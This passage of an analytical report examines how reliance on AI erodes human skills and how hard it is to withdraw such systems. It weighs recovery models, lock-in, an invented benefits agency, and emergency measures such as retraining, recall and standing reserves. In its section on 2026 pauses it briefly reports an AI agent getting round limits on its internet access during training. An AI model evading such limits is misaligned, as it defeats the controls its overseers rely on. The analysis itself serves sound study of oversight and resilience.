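But the equations on their own have no threshold at 0.85, because the skilled outcome remains stable until K reaches 1. The lower figure appears only in the simulation, where random events push some people into delegating. The starting point may also matter, because the simulated people begin with an ability of about 0.8 and already delegate a tenth of their work. An AI at 0.85 is therefore better than the average person from the first step. People who started as full experts might keep their skills even with a better AI. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis.

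They also tested unaided practice. With an AI ability of 0.9, people who had to do 20% of their tasks without AI ended with an average ability of 0.305, compared with 0.159 for people without this requirement. That is 92% higher but still less than a third of full ability, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that such a rule preserves most human capability. With 40% practice, the average reached 0.528. Frequent AI failures had a similar effect because they forced people to practise. Ability rose from 0.127 with no failures to 0.346 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time.

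### A weak calibration

Park and colleagues estimate the forgetting rate b for education, endoscopy, navigation and aviation, using one observation in each field. If people lose a fraction L of their ability in time t, then

b = −ln(1 − L) / t

A curve with one free parameter can always pass through one point, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the curve has the right shape. Park and colleagues acknowledge this but see some value in the same equations working for four different fields.

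For endoscopy, the forgetting rate of 0.02 a week comes from the fall in detection in the Polish colonoscopy study. At that rate, doctors would lose about 65% of their ability to find growths in a year. Nobody has observed a loss like this, and the Polish fall may reflect reduced attention instead of forgetting.

The aviation estimate has a different flaw. Park and colleagues treat a 38% failure rate among pilots on simulator tasks as a 38% loss of ability, but a small decline in ability can push many pilots below the pass mark. Suppose pilots' scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 5, and they need 70 to pass. About 2% fail. If the average drops by 11%, to 71.5, about 38% fail.

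Park and colleagues' largest test uses mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The first equation explains 94.6% of the variation with three parameters. However, an equation for change also needs a starting score for each country. If those scores come from the data, as they presumably do, much of the fit may only reflect that countries with high scores in 2003 usually had high scores later. Park and colleagues accept that the comparison can't establish what caused the scores to fall.

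### How long recovery takes

The claim of near-irreversibility rests on how slowly people relearn from almost nothing. Park and colleagues put the timescale at 1/(ar), which is 100/a when r is 0.01. Their own equation gives a much shorter time. If people stop delegating and D stays at zero, the time they need to get from ability H₀ to ability H₁ is

t = ln[((H₁ + r)(1 − H₀)) / ((H₀ + r)(1 − H₁))] / (a(1 + r))

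H takes about 4.6/a to rise from 0 to 0.5, and about 1.1/a to rise from 0.25 to 0.5. The figure of 100/a is too high because it is calculated from the starting speed alone, and people learn faster as they regain skill. Their speed has almost doubled by the time H reaches 0.01.

In their supplement, Park and colleagues set *a* at 0.05 per step and estimate that it takes about 2,000 steps to reach 0.5, but the formula gives 92. Elsewhere in the paper they report a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same *r*, which is much closer to 92, and in the discussion they refer to centuries.

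Converting these figures into years requires the time unit of a, and the paper doesn't use a consistent one. In the simulation, a is 0.05 per step, but the paper doesn't state how long a step is. In the estimates for the four fields, a is 1, while b is per session, week or month. If a were also per week for endoscopy, a doctor who had lost all her skill would regain half of it in under five weeks. In the fit to school scores, a is 0.013. If that were per year, the same recovery would take about 350 years, but a beginner's ordinary education, from an ability of 0.1 to 0.9, would also take more than 300 years.

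It makes more sense to base the time unit on how long training takes. If a beginner needs ten years to get from 0.1 to 0.9, the equation implies that recovery to 0.5 takes about 11 years from 0 and two and a half years from 0.25. The paper's 100/a would be about 230 years. Recovery time is also less sensitive to r than 1/(ar) suggests. If r were a hundred times smaller, perhaps because hardly any teachers or records were left, the time from 0 to 0.5 would only double.

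Eleven years is far too long for a hospital with patients waiting, but it is about the time it takes to train a new generation from scratch, and the loss is not permanent.

The trap comes mainly from the second equation. If people have recovered to 0.5 and an AI with an ability of 0.9 becomes available again, they have good reason to delegate to it, and they begin to forget as they do. They may need to avoid using it until they are nearly as good as it is. If K is 1 or higher, no recovery is safe, because even a fully skilled person gains nothing by refusing the AI's help.

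### Withdrawal and injection

In both models, people recover by doing the work themselves while the AI is withdrawn. A central bank can end a run on a bank with a loan because that bank's investments are still intact. But if outside experts raised a profession's ability from 0 to 0.5 and left the AI in place, the profession's members would soon start delegating to it again.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, outside help can restore a community's knowledge if the healthy level still exists. A community with a knowledge stock of 0.05 and an AI accuracy of 0.2 needs only about 0.03 more to cross the tipping point, and it would then recover without giving up the AI. Above an accuracy of 0.25, any knowledge that outsiders added would be lost again. The outsiders would also need to come from a community that hadn't declined. All the communities in the model are identical and use equally accurate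 AI, so they decline together, but a real country that had kept training its own people could help.

A government can start suspending the AI while the system still works, and could phase the suspension in as people relearn. A sudden failure also takes the AI away, so people start relearning at once, but they have to do the work before they have recovered the skill.

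## Why an AI system can become hard to remove

In the models of lost knowledge, a regulator withdraws the AI simply by deciding to. A real public body that has relied on a system for years also has to find people to do the work the next day, money to pay them, and enough political support to carry out the withdrawal. How hard this is depends on what the body has given up since it adopted the system.

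### One agency, step by step

An invented agency receives 200,000 claims for disability benefit a year. It employs 400 officers, and each of them decides 500 claims.

The agency begins with a pilot. Officers still decide every claim, and an AI system makes its own recommendation on a tenth of them so that managers can compare the results. The agency can remove the system at this point just by ending a contract, and no claimant would notice.

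The pilot goes well, so the agency redesigns its work around the system, which now settles the three-quarters of claims that look simple. Officers used to handle a claim from start to finish, but now they specialise in doubtful cases and appeals. The online form now collects the information the system needs. To remove the system, the agency would have to bring back the old forms and procedures and give officers a refresher on simple claims. That might take a few months, but everyone who used to do the work is still on the payroll.

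Once the system handles 150,000 claims a year, the agency needs only 100 officers, and it lets 300 posts lapse as people leave. It also stops recording the reasons for each decision, because the database holds the system's scores. If the agency removed the system now, its officers could decide 50,000 claims a year and 150,000 would go unanswered. If hiring and training 300 replacements took 18 months, 225,000 claims would be waiting by then, and the 400 officers could only keep up with new ones. To clear the backlog within three years, the agency would need another 150 officers. Officers would also have to work out why existing claimants had qualified, since the reasons are no longer in the files.

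Other public bodies have connected their own software to the system's scores. The housing office uses them to rank applicants, and hospitals use them to waive charges. An officer who decides a claim by hand gives a yes or no with reasons, not a score from 0 to 100, so each of these bodies would have to change its software, and perhaps its rules, before the agency could remove the system. The agency would have to wait for the slowest of them.

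By this time several groups gain from keeping the system. Its supplier wants to keep the contract. The finance ministry has already spent the saved salaries, 15 million a year at 50,000 per officer, on something else. Most claimants get a decision in two days instead of six weeks. A minister who wanted to remove the system would have to take money from another programme and make most claimants wait longer. The people who would benefit from removing it are the claimants it wrongly refuses, but they are scattered and may not know that it made a mistake.

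The faster decisions are a benefit, and a system that is hard to remove because it works well isn't a problem in itself. An agency can also stop partway. In this example, cutting the officers' posts adds the most to the difficulty of removing the system, so an agency that redesigned its work but kept its officers could still remove it fairly easily.

An automated system is also harder to remove when people are waiting for its output. From the mid-2010s, Australia's government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to demand money back from welfare recipients. The scheme averaged people's yearly income and involved no AI. Government lawyers had doubted its legality as early as 2014, but it ran for years, partly because the budget counted on the money. The government was able to drop the averaging method almost at once in November 2019 because nobody depended on receiving debt notices.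 A system that approves payments is much harder to switch off because people need the money.

### Lock-in and switching costs

Economists call it lock-in when people keep a technology because leaving it has become too expensive or difficult, or because too many others have chosen it. Brian Arthur's 1989 article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* presents the classic model, in which two technologies compete and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it (increasing returns). Adopters with different preferences arrive one at a time in random order, and they also consider how many people have already chosen each technology.

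Suppose half of all agencies prefer human assessors by 10 points and half prefer an AI system by 10 points. Each earlier adopter adds 2 points to the option it chose, because trained staff and compatible software become easier to find. If AI is ahead by n adopters, an agency that would rather have human assessors chooses AI anyway once

2n > 10

or from a lead of six. After that every newcomer chooses AI, and the lead can only grow. With these numbers, one option locks in after 36 adoptions on average, and chance decides which. Human assessors could win just as easily.

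Arthur's model explains what newcomers choose. For an agency that already has the system, the switching cost matters more. Let h be the yearly harm the system does, s the yearly saving, i the interest rate and C the one-off cost of removal. Removing the system is worthwhile if

(h − s) / i > C

Suppose the invented agency's system saves 15 million a year in salaries, but its wrong refusals do 18 million worth of harm. Removing it would then bring a net gain of 3 million a year, which at 5% interest is worth 60 million today if it continues indefinitely. The agency should remove the system if doing so costs 1 million, but keep it if removal costs 70 million, even though it should never have adopted it.

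Lock-in therefore doesn't prove that anyone is making a mistake now. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made a related argument about the QWERTY keyboard, the standard example of lock-in, in their 1990 article *The Fable of the Keys*. They found that the evidence for a better keyboard was weak and came partly from August Dvorak, who had patented the rival layout. They also argued that if an alternative is better by more than the cost of switching, somebody can usually profit by organising the switch. This argument is weaker for a public agency, because claimants who are wrongly refused can't take their business elsewhere.

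### Unemployment benefits in 2020

When the pandemic put millions of Americans out of work in the spring of 2020, many states struggled to pay unemployment benefits. New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the state's benefits system ran on mainframe computers more than 40 years old.

States had kept such systems because each year it was cheaper than replacing them. Pennsylvania had hired IBM to replace its own, but let the contract lapse in 2013, when the project was more than three years late and about $60 million over budget. It still had the old system when the pandemic brought a flood of claims, and keeping it was no longer the cheaper choice.

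Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefit, partly because officials said that many states' old computers could not quickly be changed to pay a share of each person's former wages. As a result, most recipients were entitled to more than they had earned at work. Lawmakers adapted a national policy to what the software could calculate, much as other bodies in the example of the invented agency adapted their software to the system's output.

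The historian Mar Hicks argued in the magazine *Logic* that New Jersey's COBOL programs had largely coped and that the newer website in front of them had failed. Florida had replaced its system in 2013, and the new one performed terribly in 2020. So the usual explanation, that old code collapsed, is at least partly wrong. The case is good evidence that public bodies find it hard to leave a system they depend on, but it doesn't show that they would have been better off leaving.

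An AI system could in one respect be harder to replace than a COBOL program. A programmer who knows COBOL can read how the program calculates a benefit and write the same rules in another language. An AI system that learned from past decisions contains no written rules to copy, so an agency would have to go back to the statute and decide again how to apply it.

### What happens when people lose access

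Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban later that month. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared activity in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

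The 50% figure refers only to the likelihood that a developer published a new release of a program, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or another organisation. Broader measures of their output showed no significant change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. They found no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output, though these developers did slightly less routine work, such as resolving reported problems. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to show some output in the two business days after the ban, and the effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that inexperienced people may lose time on ChatGPT's errors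 because they are slower to spot them.

The ban was a weak test of dependence. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard, or get around the block with a virtual private network. ChatGPT was only four months old, so people had had little time to build their work around it.

By 2026 some developers were much less willing to work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had been running an experiment in which experienced developers submitted tasks from their own projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. The experiment covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but METR concluded that the results were unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because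 they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

METR thinks a minority of developers and tasks are affected. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. The developers' reluctance to work without AI isn't evidence that they had lost skill. They had a median of ten years' experience, and one compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which suggests that this developer could still do the work. But if a manager wanted to remove the tools, staff might object or leave.

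Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. The participants put tasks off and settled for rougher writing, and they often underestimated how long a job would take. Some turned to other people for help and found them more useful than the model. The researchers interpret the disruption as a sign that people had arranged their work around instant help, and not as a loss of skill. Their participants were less sure. All ten reported that language models had hindered them in developing skills, and one student said she had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and had no real wish to learn how. She had never acquired the skill, so a longer withdrawal would not have brought it back. (The researchers had recruited people who scored as dependent, so the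 ten aren't typical users.)

Outages can cut off access to AI without anyone deciding to do so. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok all had serious faults. Such failures are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that it was unusual for all three to fail at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that OpenAI fixed a routing error after about half an hour but then had more errors, and that some Grok services had trouble for about three and a half hours. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. According to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, the coding tool Cursor, which runs on several companies' models, also had problems and blamed the faults at Claude and Grok. Cursor's customers could therefore depend on Claude without a contract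 with Anthropic.

Disruptions may be getting more frequent, but the figure that seems to show this most strongly is unreliable. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an analysis of user complaints about four AI services in the United States. Days of major disruption rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. The analysis counted a day as a major disruption if complaints about a service exceeded ten times that service's median for the whole period. Claude had almost no complaints in early 2025, which lowered its median, so growth in its number of users could have produced many of those days even if it had not become less reliable.

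Short disruptions show that people depend on a system, but they do not show that people have permanently lost the ability to work without it. An engineer who expects Claude to be back by lunchtime has good reason to wait, even if she can program well unaided. A few hours or days is also too little time to relearn skills, hire staff or change procedures, which removing the system would require.

### Dependence across the economy, the state and culture

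The invented agency still has a minister who could order the system's removal and enforce the order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a society could lose this ability too, because dependence on AI in one area weakens the people who might reverse it in another.

Kulveit and his colleagues argue that if AI does most of the work, employees have little leverage from striking and less money to spend. The government then collects more of its revenue from AI profits and less from wages, so it has less need to keep citizens productive and content. They compare this to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their taxpayers. Governments have also always needed people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse orders. AI systems could remove that check. Culture may not be much of a check either, since companies that profit from AI can use their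 wealth to shape public opinion as well as policy.

Kulveit and his colleagues argue that these areas may not correct each other, because influence can run in either direction. A state could regulate companies that replace people too quickly, but companies can also influence the state. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to sway governments and public attitudes. Kulveit and his colleagues also think that a correction can shift the burden somewhere more fragile. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays an income to everyone who has lost their wages. This solves the immediate economic problem, but citizens now depend on the state for their income, and the state no longer needs their taxes. If the government later ignores them, they have less power to bargain than they did as taxpayers.

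All of this can happen without a malicious AI system. Each company or government only has to adopt whatever works better than its current staff, and those that hold back lose ground to competitors.

The argument relies on AI outperforming people in almost every role, which hasn't happened. The comparison with oil states is also weakened by a 2011 study, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, in which Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument, because most don't work and many live partly on payments from the state, yet politicians in democracies court them for their votes. Kulveit and his colleagues could answer that pensioners benefit from a state that still needs workers, who expect to be pensioners one day. Nobody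 has seen a democracy that needs hardly any of its citizens' work, so it's hard to say how much influence votes alone would give people.

Direct evidence is thin and comes from individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values or lead the user to act against those values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Two of the researchers had also worked on the argument about gradual disempowerment, so they had no obvious reason to play the problem down. However, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm more favourably than usual. If people like the exchanges in which they hand over their judgment, a company that follows its customers' ratings won't correct the problem. The study doesn't show whether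 voters or ministers are losing the power to reverse anything.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, goes further and claims that recovery becomes infeasible once an institution's capacity falls below a threshold. The mechanism is believable on a small scale, since rebuilding expertise takes years of steady funding and each new crisis diverts money and analysts. Sahoo also estimates that safeguards such as rights to contest decisions would only delay the point of no return, from 15 to 20 years to 25 to 35 years, but this estimate comes from a simulation and is not based on any institution's actual decline.

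### The pauses of 2026

Several events in 2026 seem to show that people can still stop AI once it is under way. OpenAI recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it suspended part of its training for two weeks in the summer and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it paused training again after an agent got round limits on its internet access during training, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

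OpenAI made these decisions even though they presumably cost it money and slowed it down in a competitive market. But no hospital or benefits office relied on an unfinished training run or on a model the public had never used.

The suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 is a somewhat better test, because customers already had access. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, according to its statement quoted in Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for selected American organisations.

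In June 2026, a government could therefore make a leading AI company withdraw its newest model worldwide almost overnight. This is evidence that governments still have the authority to reverse course, but it doesn't refute Kulveit and his colleagues, who describe a loss that builds up as AI replaces people.

It provides much less evidence about dependence. The order came three days after the release, according to InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026), and it did not affect Anthropic's older models. Customers had barely begun the equivalent of the benefits agency's pilot and could return to what they had used the week before. Even so, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia advised InfoCom's readers to treat access to such models as "conditional infrastructure", because a rule aimed at foreigners had cut off everyone.

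These cases show that reversal is possible before an organisation depends on a system. None of them involved removing a system after an organisation had used it for years and let its staff go, so they don't show how much harder reversal becomes by then. If an order like the one in June came when the benefits agency had relied on Fable 5 for five years and had 100 officers left, the government would have to choose within days between enforcing its order and paying disabled people on time. It would probably exempt the agency.

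## Which emergency measures could restore lost capacity

A government that ordered the invented benefits agency to stop using its AI system would have only days to find 300 more people who can decide claims. It could retrain people, recall former officers, borrow staff from abroad, work from old manuals or turn to another AI system. Each measure would have to meet the same four conditions as a bank rescue: match, supply, timing and a rescuer able to act. Governments and health services have tried several of these measures in real emergencies, though not to replace skills that people had lost to AI.

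### Paying people to retrain

Money can restore lost capacity fairly quickly when people once had the skill. In Britain, the regulator of physiotherapists, radiographers and several other health professions requires people returning to practice to complete 30 days of study and supervised practice after two to five years away, and 60 days after a longer absence. Thom, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Return to Practice Programme Evaluation*, studied a programme in England that advised these returners, gave each up to £500 for expenses and paid up to £1,500 to the organisations that trained them. By June 2019, 268 of the 523 people who enrolled had rejoined the professional register, and 134 of those had found professional work.

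Some of the others may still have been preparing. Sixty days is also only a rule, since the regulator reviews a form listing what returners did and requires the same after six years away as after twenty. Still, sixty days is a small fraction of the original training, which fits the research on relearning. Returners also faced obstacles besides money. They complained of too few relevant courses, and the few employers whom Thom and colleagues interviewed mostly preferred to take people they already knew.

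Newcomers take much longer. Someone without experience needs two to six years to go from application to full certification as an air traffic controller, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025). About 43% of those who started at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) training academy between 2017 and 2022 had left by 2024. In fiscal year 2025 the FAA raised starting pay for student controllers by nearly 30% and hired 2,028 trainees, the most since 2008, according to its *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan*. It also lost 1,460 controllers and trainees that year. If 43% of the 2025 trainees also leave, fewer than 1,200 will remain.

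Part of the delay comes from screening rather than training. Some applicants need an extra psychological evaluation, which has taken more than two years on average, and the FAA has begun to shorten the wait by paying evaluators more and adding staff. Adding teachers is harder because working controllers have to oversee some of the academy's training, and GAO reports that facilities short of staff may be reluctant to release them. An emergency can also reduce training just when an organisation most wants to increase it. During the pandemic, many facilities stopped or slowed on-the-job training so that they could keep directing air traffic with as few people present as possible.

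### Recalling people who have left

Recalling former staff looks like the closest match to a central bank's loan, because they already have the skill. Britain tried this in the spring of 2020, when the nursing regulator opened a temporary register to nurses who had left the profession within the previous three years, and later to those who had left within five. NHS England's *7-Point Plan Nursing Review Group* (2020) traced what happened to these nurses.

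| Stage | Nurses |
|---|---|
| Eligible across the UK | 73,000 |
| Joined the temporary register | 14,251 |
| Passed checks, details sent to employers | 3,490 |
| Employed through the national scheme | 1,007 |

Only about 1.4% of the eligible nurses, or 7% of those who volunteered, ended up working through the scheme. (The reviewers say these 1,007 nurses were 9% of those whose details went to employers, but the correct share is 29%. The 9% figure matches their share of the volunteers with addresses in England.) The count leaves out an unknown number of nurses who went straight to a local hospital.

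NHS England's *Focus on recruitment* reported that 2,140 returners across all professions were employed at the time, and attributed this number to hospitals coping with the peak and needing fewer people than expected. Hospital nursing directors disputed this, telling the reviewers that they would have hired more returners if they had known more about them. A volunteer's details took an average of 26.5 days to get from the completed survey to an employer, and often didn't include the nurse's skills. Nobody had identified the former intensive-care nurses when intensive care was busiest. The total for all professions eventually passed 4,000, according to NHS England's *Clinicians considering a return to the NHS*, but that includes people who later gave vaccinations.

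A staffing agency within the health service filled far more shifts per person with people whom a hospital already knew. It placed 4,866 of them, about half of them healthcare assistants, and they worked 134,458 shifts, or about 28 each. Another 3,001 nurses and midwives who were ready to work but unknown to any hospital averaged six shifts. The difference suggests that a list of available staff is far less useful than existing working relationships with hospitals, though the people whom hospitals knew may also have been more willing to work.

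Eleven nursing directors said that hospitals supplied over 75% of the increase in nurses on Covid wards by moving existing staff, which they could do because they had stopped non-urgent care. Moving staff works when one kind of work suddenly grows and another can wait, but it would not help a hospital where nobody can read scans.

The British nurses had been away for five years at most, and some of them still felt overwhelmed on the wards and gave up. In the radiology department that has relied on AI for ten years, anyone who retired at the start has been away for ten. The pool of people to call back also shrinks as they die. In the early 1980s a retired US Navy captain, Terry Carraway, founded a group to keep in touch with people who had taught navigation by the stars, in case the country ever had to switch off GPS. At its peak the group had more than 500 navigators. It disbanded in 2002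 because the old navigators had died, Carraway told the Associated Press for *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*.

### Borrowing from abroad

Experts from another country would supply the missing skill if their country had kept it and could spare them. Britain's submarine builders got useful help from an American firm in this way. Such help would be harder to get in an emergency that affects many countries at once, because each country has reason to keep its experts at home.

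A temporary register can also add fewer workers than the number who join it. In 2020, 1,718 nurses who had trained abroad joined Britain's temporary register, but many already worked in the health service and were only waiting for a final examination. NHS England counted 723 who had not worked there before, and could not rule out that some had come from care homes, which also needed nurses.

A hospital could hire radiologists in other countries to read its scans remotely. That removes much of the delay of bringing them in, but it still depends on radiologists elsewhere having kept up the practice. It wouldn't help if radiologists everywhere had handed over the same work and could no longer do it.

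### Paper, and Ireland's four months without computers

Archives and manuals are cheap to copy and available immediately if someone has kept them offline, but readers need some skill to use them. The makers of Fogbank found that old records could omit an essential detail.

Ireland's public health service had to fall back on paper in 2021. On 14 May criminals encrypted many of its computers and demanded almost $20 million. The service refused to pay and shut down its whole network of more than 70,000 devices. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), it took 130 days to decrypt every server and restore 99% of the applications.

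Staff went back to pen and paper, and services such as blood tests continued more slowly. Hospitals could still take X-rays, but doctors couldn't see a patient's earlier images or send new ones to another hospital. Without prompts on a screen, staff may have failed to record some information. Radiotherapy stopped at five centres, all the public ones in the country according to *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy*. Private hospitals took urgent radiotherapy patients. According to The Stack, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services. Nobody has worked out how many cancelled appointments were due to the attack, because the pandemic was also causing cancellations.

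The health service spent €51 million responding to the attack in 2021. That excludes costs at hospitals run by voluntary bodies and the staff time spent keeping paper records and typing them up afterwards. NetSec.news' *Ransomware Attack on HSE in Ireland Has Cost More Than €80 Million* gives a total of €80 million by October 2022, but its figure for 2021 is lower than the state auditor's, so the two sources probably include different costs.

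For these four months, doctors and nurses were without their records and means of communication, but they still knew how to examine and treat people. *A resilient workforce*, a study based on interviews with staff, concludes that they made up for a system that wasn't resilient and suffered greatly as a result. If computers had also been making the diagnoses, paper forms would have been of little use.

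Skilled staff could not always work without computers. Radiotherapy depends on computers to plan and deliver the dose, so staff could not have continued by hand even with practice. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* describes a French case in which surgeons at a hospital in Dax still had the skill to operate but cancelled operations because staff could no longer trace which instruments were sterile.

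The Irish emergency ended when the computers came back, and how soon that happened depended heavily on luck. Six days after the attack, the criminals posted a key that unlocked the files. According to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer without the key, because the service would have had to rebuild from backups that were only periodically copied to tape. The service also had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, and doctors, nurses and midwives got clinical indemnity, which protects them against claims over their care, only a week into the emergency. An organisation could arrange both the list and the indemnity long before an emergency.

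### Standing reserves

A standing reserve is the people, equipment and procedures that an organisation keeps ready to do a task without the AI system. It comes closer to a last-resort backstop than retraining or recall does, because the skill is already there when the system fails.

The US Navy ended fleet training in celestial navigation, or navigating by the stars, in 2006, then resumed it for ships' navigators in 2011 and at the Naval Academy in 2015. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) describes the academy's version as three hours of principles and theory within a longer course. These students did not learn to use a sextant, the instrument that measures the height of a star above the horizon, according to *Ocean Navigator*. The Navy's school for surface officers gave navigators 26 hours of training, including sextant practice.

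After three hours of theory, an officer knows what celestial navigation is but could not use it to find her ship's position. An organisation that counts everyone who has taken a course as part of its reserve may therefore overestimate that reserve. The Navy has since expanded its training. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*, by 2026 its course for ships' navigators, which also covers electronic systems, had grown from five weeks to seven, and ships crossing open ocean had to practise celestial navigation on the way.

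In one large-scale rehearsal, the USS *Essex* sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii towards San Diego in six days without GPS or electronic navigation, according to the U.S. Navy. The voyage shows that a modern warship can navigate this way, but a supervisor of the navigation course was aboard, so it is weaker evidence of how an ordinary crew would manage if GPS failed without warning.

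The reserve also doesn't need to perform as well as the system it backs up. A skilled navigator with a sextant can place a ship to within about a mile and a half, whereas GPS is accurate to within feet, but a mile and a half is close enough for a Navy ship to cross an ocean.

A hospital could size a reserve in the same way. Suppose its AI system reads 400 scans a day, 60 of them urgent, and four radiologists have kept up their skills and can each read 40 a day unaided. When the system fails, they can read every urgent scan and 100 others, leaving 240 a day unread. If retraining other doctors takes 60 working days, the backlog will reach 14,400 scans, but no urgent patient will have gone without a reading. In a hospital with no reserve, the same retraining would come far too late, and nobody on the staff could teach it.

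A hospital uses a standing reserve after a failure, but has to pay for it and practise with it beforehand. If the hospital waits until the failure to assemble one, it will have to recall retired radiologists instead. In this respect, a standing reserve is more like the capital a bank holds against losses than a loan from a central bank, and it is at least partly a form of prevention.

### AI as its own backstop

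The measures discussed so far rely on people to make up for lost human ability, but another AI system could also take over when one fails. A hospital whose AI system fails mainly needs its scans read, and it may not matter to the patient who or what reads them. AI could also help people relearn the work if they ever wanted to.

A supplier can copy a working AI system to a thousand hospitals, much as a central bank can create money, while a trained radiologist can only be in one hospital at a time. This is a serious objection to the whole argument that human capacity has no backstop. In Ireland, people kept the health service running for four months, but restoring the machines ended the emergency.

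How far the objection succeeds depends on what has failed.

**One supplier fails.** Probably the most common failure is that one supplier goes bankrupt, has an outage or withdraws its product while another supplier's system can still do the same work. A hospital that has already connected and tested a second system might switch within hours. One that hasn't would first have to sign a contract, connect the software and check the results on its own patients, which could take months. An older version on the hospital's own machines would also help, as older models helped customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026.

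A second supplier can fully replace a failed one only if it also has enough spare computers. Suppose three suppliers each do a third of a country's AI work and each could take on 20% more. If one fails, the other two can absorb only 40% of its work. To cover the rest, they would have to build data centres, which takes much longer than it takes a central bank to create money.

**All comparable systems could fail together** if they share a data centre, a security flaw or a blind spot about a new disease, or if a government bans them all. Suppose a hospital's main system and its backup are each down on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both will be down on about one day in 27 years. If half of each system's failures have a cause that also stops the other, both will be down nearly two days a year. Nobody has measured how often real AI systems fail from shared causes. The simultaneous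 faults in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in September 2026 may have been a coincidence, but they are a reason not to assume independence.

A backup has to fail for different reasons than the system it replaces, so another system of the same kind isn't enough. This is why the Navy went back to sextants, which satellite jamming doesn't affect, instead of relying only on more electronics. For some tasks, a much simpler program might be different enough. For others, people are the most different backup available, as long as they have kept the skill.

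**The systems work, but people can no longer judge or overrule them.** Suppose the benefits agency's system begins to refuse claims that the law allows. The agency buys a second system, which learned from the same past decisions and agrees with the first. No officer is left who can tell whether they are right. If the two systems disagree, the agency knows which claims to look at, but somebody still has to decide which system is right.

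A second AI system can help more when independent evidence can show which system is right. If two systems disagree about a scan, a biopsy may settle the question. No such check exists for whether someone meets a legal test for disability, because the dispute is partly about what the test should mean. Replacing one system with another restores an agency's output, but its staff remain just as unable to supervise the new system. If AI systems eventually check one another more reliably than people could, the quality of decisions may not suffer, but people would still have lost the ability to take the task back.

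Training in manual navigation may also help during ordinary operations. Walter O'Donnell, who supervises the Navy's navigators' course, told the U.S. Department of War that officers who start with manual methods can look at the electronic display and say, "that doesn't look right". This is an instructor's opinion of his own course, not a test result, but a spare computer wouldn't provide the benefit he describes.

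AI tutors could help where judgment has been lost, because they would restore the skill itself. A tutor could show each trainee scans from an archive, ask for a diagnosis and compare it with what surgeons later found. Well-designed AI tutors have done well in trials, but they were teaching students short topics, and nobody has used an AI tutor to rebuild a lost profession.

In air traffic control, for example, the FAA academy's course takes newcomers four to six months of the two to six years from application to full certification. A tutor that halved the course would save two to three months. It might help more by easing the shortage of instructors and simulators, but trainees would still have to direct live traffic under an experienced controller.

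AI tutors would also help much less if people wanted the skill back because they no longer trusted the AI systems. Records of past cases with known outcomes would then be more useful, but someone would have to have kept them.

The claim that no backstop exists is therefore overstated for a local loss, which a hospital can often cover with help from neighbouring hospitals, staff who left recently or another supplier. The claim is much better supported when every organisation loses human judgment at once. In that case, only a reserve of people who have been kept in practice can meet the need in time, and only as far as their numbers allow.

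| Measure | Match | Supply | Timing | Rescuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
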